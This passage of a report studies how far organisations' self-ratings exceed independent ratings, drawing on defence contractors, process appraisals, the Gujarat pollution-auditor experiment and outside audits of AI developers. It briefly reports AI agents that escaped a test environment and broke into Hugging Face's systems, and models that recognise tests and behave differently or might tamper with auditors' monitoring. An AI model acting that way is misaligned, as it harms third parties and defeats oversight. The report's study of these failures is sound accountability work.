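The detailed results also allow a rough estimate of the inflation. The two assessors gave different grades in about a fifth of the 376 pairs of ratings across all 15 processes. In about 35 pairs, or 9%, they disagreed on the more important question of whether the practice was at least largely adequate. About 20 of those 35 came from the two processes where the insider was more generous overall, and about six came from maintenance, where he was harsher overall. If the insider gave the higher rating in all 20 and the lower rating in all six, and the other disagreements cancelled out, the insiders overstated roughly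 4% of practices on balance.

This figure comes from one assessment at one company, and a different outside rater or manager could have changed it a lot. El Emam and colleagues call any advice based on their findings about bias tentative, partly because nobody had yet checked whether two insiders or two outsiders would differ in the same way. The conditions also favoured honest ratings. The insiders had fresh training, had no stake in the particular projects they rated, and knew that someone else was rating the same evidence. The assessment was a trial of a new standard, so probably no contract depended on it. A company that fills in a customer's questionnaire alone has more opportunity and reason to exaggerate.

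### Later trials and the effect of simpler scales

Other SPICE trials give a better idea of how much agreement between assessors varies. *Interrater agreement in SPICE-based assessments* (El Emam, Goldenson and colleagues, 1996) describes an earlier trial that covered two of the same processes, software design and quality management. Both processes met the benchmark in both trials. El Emam later combined the results for 70 process instances from 19 projects at seven European organisations in *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies* (1998). Half of the kappas were above 0.62, a quarter above 0.78 and a quarter below 0.44. He advised assessors to aim for at least 0.63 and to suspect the method if they got less than 0.45.

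El Emam left one case out of these figures because an assessor in the aircraft trial had shown extreme bias. The omitted case was presumably the Chief Systems Designer's rating of maintenance. Leaving it out makes sense for a benchmark of how much ratings normally vary. But a scorer who wants to know how far an insider's rating can differ from an outsider's needs such cases, and should check whether other researchers have removed theirs.

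*The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments* (Simon, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) reports a study in which two outsiders rated 40 process instances at the drug company Sanofi in France. Kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.86 across five aspects of the processes. These values aren't directly comparable with the aircraft company's lower ones, because Simon and colleagues used a weighted version of kappa that penalises near misses less. The two assessors had also worked together before, so they may have agreed because they had picked up the same habits, including the same mistakes.

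Giving raters fewer grades to choose from improves agreement only in some cases. At the aircraft company, merging the four grades into two (fully or largely, and partially or not) substantially improved agreement on five processes. Kappa for implementing the software design rose from 0.33 to 0.68, so those assessors had mostly been choosing different neighbouring grades. For quality assurance, it fell from 0.28 to 0.19. Simon and colleagues found no general improvement at Sanofi, where the four-point scale usually gave the highest kappa. On one aspect, moving to two grades cut kappa from 0.60 to zero because nearly all the ratings then fell into the same grade. A pass-or-fail scale can save assessors from arguing about "largely" and "partially", but it won't correct a rater who consistently rates too high or too low, and it hides how far apart the two raters were.

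All these trials probably understate how much raters would disagree about AI developers. The two raters always heard the same interviews and saw the same documents, because interviewing everyone twice would have cost too much and the staff might have learned the right answers from the first round. El Emam points out that this tests only the ratings, since two teams working separately would also gather different evidence. Someone who scores an AI company from its public documents has seen far less than the employee who filled in the survey, so the two could disagree a great deal even if both were careful and honest.

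### Defence contractors with contracts at stake

The US Department of Defense requires contractors that handle certain sensitive government information to meet 110 security requirements, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology as SP 800-171, and to report a score for how well they meet them. A firm that meets all of them scores 110. It loses points for each one it misses, and the lowest possible score is −203. For years, most contractors calculated their own scores.

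MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, reported a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSECORP admitted both facts when it agreed to pay $4.6 million in 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. It had only 22% of the required controls in place when the consultant examined it, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*.

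The defense contractor LOGZONE gave itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021, but the Defense Contract Management Agency gave it −170 in February 2024, according to Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement With Defense Contractor* (2026).

| Contractor | Own score | Later outside score | Gap | Gap as a share of the 313-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | 104 | −142 | 246 | 79% |
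| LOGZONE | 110 | −170 | 280 | 89% |

Security at either firm may have slipped between the two ratings, which were 18 months apart for MORSECORP and 28 months apart for LOGZONE, but it is hard to believe that it slipped this far.

A reader who had seen MORSECORP's security plan might have caught the problem with its score. Under the Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020), a contractor bases its own score on a review of its security plans. MORSECORP admitted that it had no consolidated written plan for each of its systems before January 2021. According to Alston & Bird, that gap ended on 21 January, the day the company submitted its score. Anyone who saw that date on the plan would have had good reason to ask how carefully the company had reviewed it.

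These cases show how wrong a self-score can be, but not how often self-scores are wrong. The MORSECORP settlement came from a whistleblower's lawsuit, and press releases about fraud don't cover contractors whose scores were accurate. A useful average would have to include those contractors.

The government's published findings don't compare what defense contractors claimed about their cybersecurity with what assessors later found. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, mentions that the Defense Department's Inspector General found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements. The Inspector General also found that the department had often failed to check whether they did, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center*. Both findings give reason to be suspicious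 of contractors' self-ratings.

Inside Defense's *Pentagon agency to conduct contractor compliance survey based on NIST standard* reports that Pentagon assessors planned to examine companies that had given themselves a range of scores and look for patterns. The study could have shown how far self-ratings exceed independent ratings, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published the results.

The public evidence is a yearly survey of contractors by Merrill Research, commissioned by the security company CyberSheath. MeriTalk and Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) report the average scores, and Cybersecurity Dive reports the share of contractors with high confidence in their self-assessed readiness.

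| Year | Average self-reported score | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −25 | |
| 2023 | −15 | |
| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
| 2025 | +33 | 89% |
| 2026 | +51 | 65% |

Until 2025, the average score contractors reported was negative, meaning they fell well short of the requirements, even though a better score would have made them look like safer suppliers. Firms therefore do not always inflate their self-reports as much as they can, even when money is at stake. However, a third of the firms surveyed in 2026 had not submitted a score, and these may well have been the weaker ones.

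Scores then rose by 45 points in a year. In October 2024 the department had finalised a certification programme under which many contractors would need an outside assessment. Contractors may have improved their security because inspectors were coming, or they may have exaggerated their scores because a low one would now lose them work. Either could explain the fall in confidence, since a firm that had exaggerated would be nervous, and so would a firm that had improved but then learned how much evidence an inspector would want. Without a second rating of the same firms, nobody can tell how much of the rise reflects better security.

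Outside assessments would have supplied that second rating, but in July 2026 the department suspended the phase of the programme that required them because they would have cost companies too much. According to GAO, the department had earlier estimated the cost at between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type of assessment.

### Why self-ratings come out too high

According to *Cost Implications of Interrater Agreement for Software Process Assessments* (El Emam, Simon and colleagues, 1998), two assessors can disagree about the same evidence because they took different notes, because they couldn't tell neighbouring grades apart, or because one of them tends to rate high or low. An organisation that rates itself may also want a good result. How much a scorer should discount a high rating depends on the reason for it, and one reason may justify no discount.

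The most obvious reason companies overrate themselves is incentive, which is easiest to recognise when a company learns that its rating is wrong and doesn't correct it. MORSECORP's original score of 104 might have been an honest mistake. But after its consultant reported −142, the company left the old score in the government's system for another eleven months and corrected it only after receiving a subpoena, a delay that ignorance can't explain. The equivalent for an AI developer would be leaving a system card uncorrected after its own staff find an error in it. How a company has handled past errors is therefore better evidence of its honesty than how modest its ratings sound.

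People can also be sincerely wrong, because they don't know the standard or don't know what their organisation is doing. El Emam, Simon and colleagues cite a study that found substantial differences between assessors who had done at least one assessment and people who had only been trained. Inexperience might explain some of the gaps at the aircraft company, where the insiders had just finished a course. AI developers often write their own standards, so they are more likely to be wrong about what their staff and systems do than about what the standard says. During the eleven months when Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off on its contractor platforms, an employee could have said in good faith that the filters covered all its traffic.

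A firm's confidence in its self-rating is a poor guide to whether that rating is too high. SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors* reports that, in a survey by the software company Kiteworks, 80% of the defence contractors with the weakest compliance scores believed their scores would withstand review. A firm that honestly gives itself a low score has good reason to expect a reviewer to agree, so the figure doesn't show much until somebody reviews the scores.

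When rating criteria are vague, a company can rate itself generously without saying anything false. On the SPICE scale, a practice was "largely adequate" if it largely satisfied its purpose and "partially adequate" if it did little to satisfy it. A practice that half satisfied its purpose could get either grade, and the people who run it will naturally choose the better one. This usually produces a gap of one grade between the self-rating and the independent rating, whereas a false claim or a serious misunderstanding can produce a gap of two or three. The best remedy is to write down examples of each grade before anybody starts rating. If the company and the outsider still disagree by one grade, it is reasonable to discount the company's self-rating slightly.

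Finally, an insider who gives a higher rating may be right. The employee who rated quality assurance at the aircraft company said he had relevant information that the outsider lacked, and AI developers can say this about almost everything they do. The assessor should ask for that information, and raise the rating if the insider can produce a record or name a colleague who will confirm it. Otherwise the lower rating should stand, because any company could improve its score by mentioning evidence that nobody else can see. An employee who rates the company lower than outsiders do deserves particular attention, since that employee may also know something they don't.

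### How large a discount the evidence supports

The evidence supports marking unsupported self-ratings down, but not by the same percentage in every case. Where trained insiders worked alongside outsiders, the net inflation was around 4% of practices, too small to justify a routine discount. If an AI developer's staff rated its practices under similar conditions, a scorer could take the ratings largely at face value and concentrate on the few where staff and outsiders disagreed.

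The defence settlements show that an unchecked score near the top of the scale can come from a firm that belongs near the bottom. Subtracting the average inflation from every score doesn't solve this problem. Suppose ten contractors each report a score of 100, but one of them should have reported −140 and the other nine are right. The average inflation is 24 points. Subtracting 24 from every score leaves the nine accurate firms 24 points too low and the tenth still 216 points too high.

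The Department of Defense more sensibly leaves a contractor's own score unchanged but assigns it "Low" confidence because the contractor generated it. The confidence rises to "Medium" if officials review the security plan with the contractor, and rises again if they visit and check. Someone rating AI developers can similarly publish a company's claim next to the range of ratings that the evidence allows. For an unsupported claim that affects the company's business, that range should be wide and extend mostly downwards from the claim.

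A scorer who has to publish one number could lower a company's self-rating by one grade on a four-point scale. That would roughly correct for a generous reading of vague criteria, but it would be far too little for a case like MORSECORP's and unfair to a company that had rated itself accurately. The deduction is therefore a convention for cases where no records are available, not an estimate of how much AI developers exaggerate.

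No paired ratings are available to estimate the gap between AI developers' self-ratings and independent ratings. SaferAI scored what companies wrote in their frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded public documents and survey answers. Neither compared a company's rating of its own practices with an independent rating based on internal records. There is no good evidence on whether AI developers' self-reports are as accurate as the typical contractor's or as wrong as LOGZONE's.

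Collecting the pairs of ratings would not be expensive once outside reviewers had access. Before a review, the developer could rate 20 of its practices against written criteria and give the ratings to a third party in a sealed envelope. The reviewers would then rate the same practices without seeing the developer's ratings. Five companies would provide 100 pairs. If the ratings differed as often as they did at the aircraft company, there would be about 20 disagreements, and it would be fairly good evidence of inflation if the company's rating was the higher one in 15 of them. The chance of getting at least 15 heads in 20 coin tosses is 2%, but the evidence would be weaker than that figure suggests because one boastful manager could account for several of the 15. Developers that knew about the comparison might also rate themselves more carefully than usual, so the result would probably underestimate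 the inflation in their other self-reports.

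## Who the assessor works for and who pays

An outside assessor's rating can correct a company's self-rating only if the assessor is free to disagree with the company. An assessor may want the company's business again next year or need its permission to test the next model. A scorer therefore needs to know who employs the assessor, who chose and paid them, and what the company could take away if it disliked the result.

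### The four categories in ISO/IEC 33002

The international standard for process assessment sorts assessors into four categories by how independent they are of the organisation. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Process assessment — Guidance for performing process assessments* (2023) summarises them.

| Category | Typical assessor |
|---|---|
| A | An outside organisation that provides a fully independent service |
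| B | A team with an outside lead assessor, whose other members may work for the organisation under assessment |
| C | An internal group, such as quality assurance, with a separate reporting line |
| D | An internal consultant who helps to improve the processes and then assesses them, or a team that assesses its own organisation |

The ISO/IEC standard requires the assessment plan to state the category of the assessing body, of the lead assessor and of the other team members. A reader can then see, for example, that an independent firm led the work but the client's staff made up most of the team.

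The categories mostly concern where assessors work, and the summary doesn't mention who pays them. The guidance covers motivation separately, warning that ratings may not be comparable if an internal assessor's rewards depend on the result, or if a consultant has a long-term relationship with the organisation. So an assessor can belong in category A and still depend on the company. The table below applies the categories to the assessors an AI scorer is likely to meet.

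| Assessor | Closest category | What could bias the result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own safety team | D if it rates safeguards it helped to build, C if it rates other teams' work and reports separately | Executives control its budget and its members' careers |
| A committee of the developer's board | C | It can overrule executives but gets most of its information from them |
| A paid evaluator | A, or B if the developer's staff collect the evidence | The developer can hire somebody else next time |
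| An evaluator with free access or computing credits | A or B | The developer can withdraw the access |
| A government institute | A | It may need the developer's cooperation, and its government may want the national industry to succeed |
| A critic with no access | A | The critic may have a cause to promote, and can't see the records |

The standard requires objective evidence for each process, so a critic without access to that evidence is usually free to say anything about the company's internal practices but can't assess them.

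Most assessment of frontier models falls into categories C and D. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, confirms this in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). According to the report, internal teams typically assess both a model's capabilities and its safeguards, with outsiders brought in "where appropriate". Some companies also have an internal audit department that they call independent, but Brundage and colleagues don't consider such a department independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own.

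### "How much for a Level 2?"

Around 1994, a lead appraiser whom Koch calls Jane Smith visited a company that wanted to bid for Defense Department contracts. It needed a CMM rating of level 2, but Smith knew from earlier discussions that it was at level 1. An executive asked her and a fellow appraiser, "How much for a Level 2?" Smith walked out, but the other appraiser stayed, and the company got its rating.

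This story comes from one anonymous witness, who wasn't in the room when the others allegedly reached their agreement. But other appraisers described similar pressure. Frank Koch, a lead appraiser who happens to share the journalist's surname, said that some Chinese consulting companies promised their clients a certain level and then expected him to award it. He called this "selling a rating". A company could also use a lead appraiser from its own staff instead of an outside one. That appraiser would belong in category C at best, but customers would see the same "level 5" in the company's advertising.

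Customers could not look up which ratings were sound. The SEI received a record of every appraisal but would not name the companies rated or the appraisers it had disciplined. Will Hayes, who managed quality for the SEI's appraisal programme, acknowledged the institute revoking only one licence recently, from an appraiser who had improperly awarded a level 4.

The single revocation among about 220 appraisers is poor evidence of how common cheating was. The SEI did not monitor companies' claims, and longtime appraisers told Koch that in the early days it had seldom carried out its threats to discipline people. In the trade-press editorial *Maintain control*, Temin blamed the structure of the scheme, in which appraisers, not the institute, conferred the levels. He advised government buyers to ask when a supplier had earned its rating and whether the developers responsible for it still worked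 there.

### Disclosure, review and observation

When the SEI replaced the CMM with CMMI, it increased appraisers' training and began to review every submitted appraisal for irregularities. It also required appraisers' disclosure statements to list everyone who had taken part, and began working with appraisers on a code of ethics. A reviewer could catch a careless appraiser who had interviewed too few people, but would have more trouble catching a dishonest one, who could make the paperwork look right.

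CMMI Institute, the scheme's current owner, therefore has new appraisers observed at work. Its policy, *CMMI Certification* (2025), requires candidates to lead an appraisal in front of an experienced observer before they qualify. The institute appoints the observer, and candidates may not ask for a particular one. Candidates must not belong to the unit they appraise or have helped to create or use its processes, and the executive who sponsors the appraisal should not be one of their managers. The observer can ask to see the unit's documents to check how the candidate interpreted them. These precautions are sensible, but they cover only candidates, and an appraiser is more likely to be tempted later, when a regular client wants a better rating.

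ISO/IEC 42006 is a standard for firms that certify AI management systems. According to the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, such a firm may not sell company-specific consultancy to a client. SaferAI helped write G42's safety framework and then scored it, which a similar rule for scorecards would have prevented. The score may well be fair, but readers have to take more on trust than they do for the other eleven scores.

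### The Gujarat experiment

None of these remedies changes who chooses and pays the assessor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effects of changing this in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, working with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor every year since 1996. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

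The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one.

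| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Back-checks | None that auditors knew of | Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the back-checks |

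Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported nearly 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but only 56% of the engineers' readings were. The auditors seem to have preferred numbers that wouldn't attract attention. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

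Under the new system, the gap between auditors' and engineers' findings shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5, so false reports of compliance fell by roughly 80%. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison. When the researchers adjusted for the kinds of plants that didn't file, the reduction was 19 points instead of 23.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants that hadn't chosen them. So many auditors who misreported under the old system were willing to report accurately under the new one, and the difference was not only due to the new system attracting more honest auditors.

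About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to 0.11 when the highest 1% of readings are capped. The dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely, made most of the reductions. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment is very good evidence that the new system made auditors more honest, and somewhat weaker evidence that it made the plants cleaner.

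Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each contributed. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution levels when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomise that step separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the back-checks. And without back-checks, a plant could bribe even a randomly assigned auditor.

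They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries, and AI differs in two ways that matter. First, engineers could measure the same chimney again ten days later, and a second evaluator could rerun a capability test on the same version of a model, but nobody can rerun a judgement about whether a release committee took a warning seriously. Second, AI developers release few major models. If each result has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsifies five readings has about a two-in-three chance of having at least one repeated, while an evaluator who falsifies a single important result has only a one-in-five chance of having it repeated. A second evaluator should therefore repeat nearly all of the important tests.

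### Insiders, outsiders and mixed teams

Assessors with no ties to a company usually know less about it. An engineer on the safety team knows which tests colleagues distrust and which system holds the old approval emails. An outsider might need weeks to find this out, or might never think to ask. The SPICE trials showed that trained insiders can also be fairly strict, at least when little depends on the result.

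CMM appraisals were an attempt to combine the two. The lead appraiser, often an outsider, headed a team of the company's own employees, usually three to seven of them. Under ISO/IEC 33002, such a team belongs in category B if its leader comes from outside. One lead appraiser told Koch that the internal members had "conflicting objectives", because they had to be objective while their employer wanted a certain level. They were also effectively informing on their colleagues.

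A mixed team is easiest to trust when the insiders find and explain the evidence, and the outsiders choose the sample, interview staff with no colleagues present, and decide the rating. If an insider disagrees with the rating, the report can record the objection and the evidence for it.

A version of this problem arises when the auditors are former employees, who may understand a developer's systems better than anyone else outside it. Other industries make people wait before they audit a former employer. Brundage and colleagues think a long wait could leave AI with too few qualified auditors, so they suggest that recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions while somebody else leads the audit. They also recommend that lead auditors own no direct shares in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose any they hold. Many AI experts hold such shares,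 and former employees of a private company may be unable to sell theirs quickly, so a scorer should ask about shares even when the auditor left years ago.

### How evaluators depend on developers

According to Brundage and colleagues, probably only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. Developers take part voluntarily, and an evaluator who publishes something embarrassing may not get access to the next model. A developer can therefore pressure evaluators even if it doesn't pay them.

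The evaluator METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its money comes mainly from foundations and other donors, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. But it still depends on developers, because it makes significant use of free access to their models and needs their cooperation. METR's *Why donate?* describes a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside developers could go rogue, which METR could hardly have done if the participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had refused.

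Outsiders may not be able to see all of an evaluator's ties. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that it sorts information, including about its funding and its relationships with developers, into six levels of confidentiality, from public to tightly restricted. There are legitimate reasons for this, such as protecting an unreleased model, but it means a reader who finds no mention of a tie can't conclude that none exists.

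SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, takes payment from some developers to cover the cost of an assessment. It discloses in every public report whether it received funding, and payment never depends on the results. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

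These rules build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which several evaluation organisations set up in December 2025. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. SecureBio helped write the standard, and its account of its own compliance is a self-report. A scorer can check some of that account by looking for the funding statement in each of SecureBio's published reports. AEF-1 is voluntary, unlike the independence rules in Illinois law, which a later section covers.

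Disclosure shows readers a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms, public registers of conflicts, and limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. In other industries that limit is typically 10% or 15% of annual fees. It would be hard to meet in AI, because an evaluator that worked only for the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, and earned the same from each, would get 11% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors may need other kinds of clients. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models. These organisations could gain from a bigger market for audits, though the stricter independence rules would also bind them.

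When a report doesn't mention who chose and paid the evaluator, a scorer should ask. If nobody answers, it is safest to assume the developer did both.

### Whether reputation keeps paid evaluators honest

Defenders of paid evaluation can argue that an evaluator's business depends mostly on its credibility. If SecureBio approved a model's safeguards and a student defeated them the next day, its approval would be worth much less to every developer, including the one that had paid for it. An evaluator with several clients would be foolish to risk losing them all to please one. Brundage and colleagues make the related point that auditors' reputations rest almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their work.

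The auditors in Gujarat had reputations too, but under the old system a reputation for leniency helped them win business, because the plants hired them. Credit rating agencies, which are far better known, seem to respond to similar pressure. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

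Reputation can keep an assessor honest if people find out about the assessor's mistakes and those people influence who gets the next job. The CMM scheme did not meet the first condition, because the SEI kept the names of errant appraisers secret. AI evaluators' mistakes are easier to discover, since many evaluators publish under their own names and other researchers can attack a model once it is public. But outsiders can rarely check a confidential review of a developer's security or internal monitoring. If the reviewer wrongly approves either and no disaster follows, the mistake may never be discovered. Reputation is therefore a decent reason to trust a paid evaluator's published test results, especially if others can rerun the tests, but a much weaker reason to trust its opinion of records that nobody else will see.

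### Who else could pay

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues list several other possible funding sources. They don't recommend any yet, because there is little evidence on how well each works, but they want to see progress by the end of 2026.

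Insurers have an incentive to assess risks carefully because they lose money if they underestimate them. But their losses stop at the policy limit, so they have less reason to investigate a catastrophe that would cost a hundred times that limit. Business customers could pay for audits of the products they rely on, but they would have little reason to pay for audits of models that only the developer's staff use. A levy on all developers would spread the cost, but if an industry body chose the auditors, the developers would still collectively be the client.

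A fund run by a regulator comes closest to the Gujarat system, because the regulator could also assign the evaluators. The fund would need officials who can judge evaluators' competence, and probably a law requiring developers to contribute.

An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need developers' money, but a foundation that provides most of its budget can also influence it, perhaps towards more alarming findings. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that no evaluator should depend on a single funder and that AI companies should hold no seats on evaluators' boards.

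An evaluator with independent funding still needs access from the developer. Whoever pays, the developer should have to agree to the evaluator's access and right to publish before anyone knows the results, and should not be able to withdraw either because it dislikes the results. Several developers could try this without waiting for a law by paying fixed fees into an account that a third party controls, letting the third party draw an evaluator at random from a list of qualified ones, and paying a second evaluator to repeat the most important tests.

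## What outside reviewers of AI developers have been able to see

A company can truthfully call a model "externally reviewed" whether outsiders spent a week questioning it through the customer interface or eleven weeks in the company's offices, interviewing staff and studying internal data. Reviewers with only the customer interface may learn a good deal about the model, but almost nothing about whether the company follows its own safety rules.

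### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make these differences visible. An assurance level is a stated degree of confidence in an audit's conclusions, tied to what the auditor could see and test. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a high level doesn't mean the safeguards are good.

| | Level 1: limited | Level 2: moderate | Level 3: high | Level 4: very high |
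|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Several versions of one system through an interface, with safeguards on or off; written statements; some internal documents and interviews | Part of the inner workings of key systems; samples of test logs; decision records; incident history; interviews across teams | All models, relevant staff and safety communications; the right to examine anything | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice |
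| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Can miss | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |
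| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as of January 2026 | Possible already | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Perhaps early 2027 | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost figures are loose guesses. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

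For someone scoring a developer, the step from level 1 to level 2 matters most. Level-1 auditors rely heavily on representations, which are formal statements by company staff. Suppose a company states that its safety group read the test results before approving a release. A level-1 auditor might read the release procedure, interview the head of the group and find that the two agree. But both accounts come from the company, and the head of the group may be describing what is supposed to happen rather than what did. A level-2 auditor would ask for the decision record and a sample of the test logs, rerun some of the tests and interview people on other teams. Level-2 auditors also check that the model they examined is the one the company deployed, which would have exposed the mismatch between versions 7 and 9 of the hypothetical Model M.

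Level-2 auditors assume that the areas they sample are typical and that nobody is deceiving them. They would probably catch a company that had stopped following its procedure but could miss one that had forged the records.

An accurate finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the rest. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer that defends its public interface well but leaves its training systems and stored model weights exposed. An auditor could correctly approve the interface, but a thief who copied the weights could still run the model without any of the interface's safeguards.

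### Testing a finished model through an interface

Most outside testing has taken place shortly before a release, on a nearly final model. Testers send the model prompts through an API, an interface that lets one program query another, and study the answers. As of December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, and only a few got early or privileged access. Developers sometimes mentioned outside evaluators in a system card without naming them, so readers couldn't ask them what they had done.

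These tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, explains what the tests miss in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst risks arise while staff are using a model internally, often long before its release. Many also depend on the company's monitoring and on how staff respond to warnings, neither of which testers can see through an API. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

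The testers usually don't see the company's live systems, and the contract determines what they may publish. Some publish their own accounts. METR, for example, released summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Testing with only a customer's access does not meet level 1, which also requires some non-public information and the ability to switch safeguards off.

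### Reviewing a developer's own risk report

A developer can also let outsiders check its reasoning. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or of sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. Brundage and colleagues count the earliest among the first level-1 audits.

For its May 2026 review, METR drew on evidence from its previous one, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The May review has two versions because Anthropic planned to revise its report. The later version covers the expected changes, and METR (2026) promised another update if any differences in the final text affected its opinions. A scorer who cites a review like this should check which text the reviewers read.

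Reviewers who have both the private and public versions of a report can spot public statements that are true but incomplete. In its public report for August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

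METR published this criticism, which is good evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. But a reviewer who works mainly from a company's report and its answers to questions can't verify the figures in the private version. That would take the underlying records, and usually someone on site.

### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and records, usually in its offices. Charnock and colleagues say METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic in March 2026 was the first such assessment at a frontier developer.

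According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave the one METR employee who carried out the review substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available to answer his questions. He found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of internal AI agents, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR concluded that none of the weaknesses he found severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage.

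Anthropic received his full 26-page report, some of his METR colleagues saw a redacted version, and the public got a short summary. In May, METR published more detailed findings in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For the two months before that, outsiders could know that the exercise had taken place but had to rely on METR's word that the weaknesses weren't severe. Charnock and colleagues note that the published account doesn't mention any test of whether staff review alarms and act on them.

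The assessment at OpenAI followed an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigate on its premises. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. But Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the web version of the joint report, gives the scope as 26 June to 13 July.

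The investigators analysed roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used to coordinate. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the main model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days.

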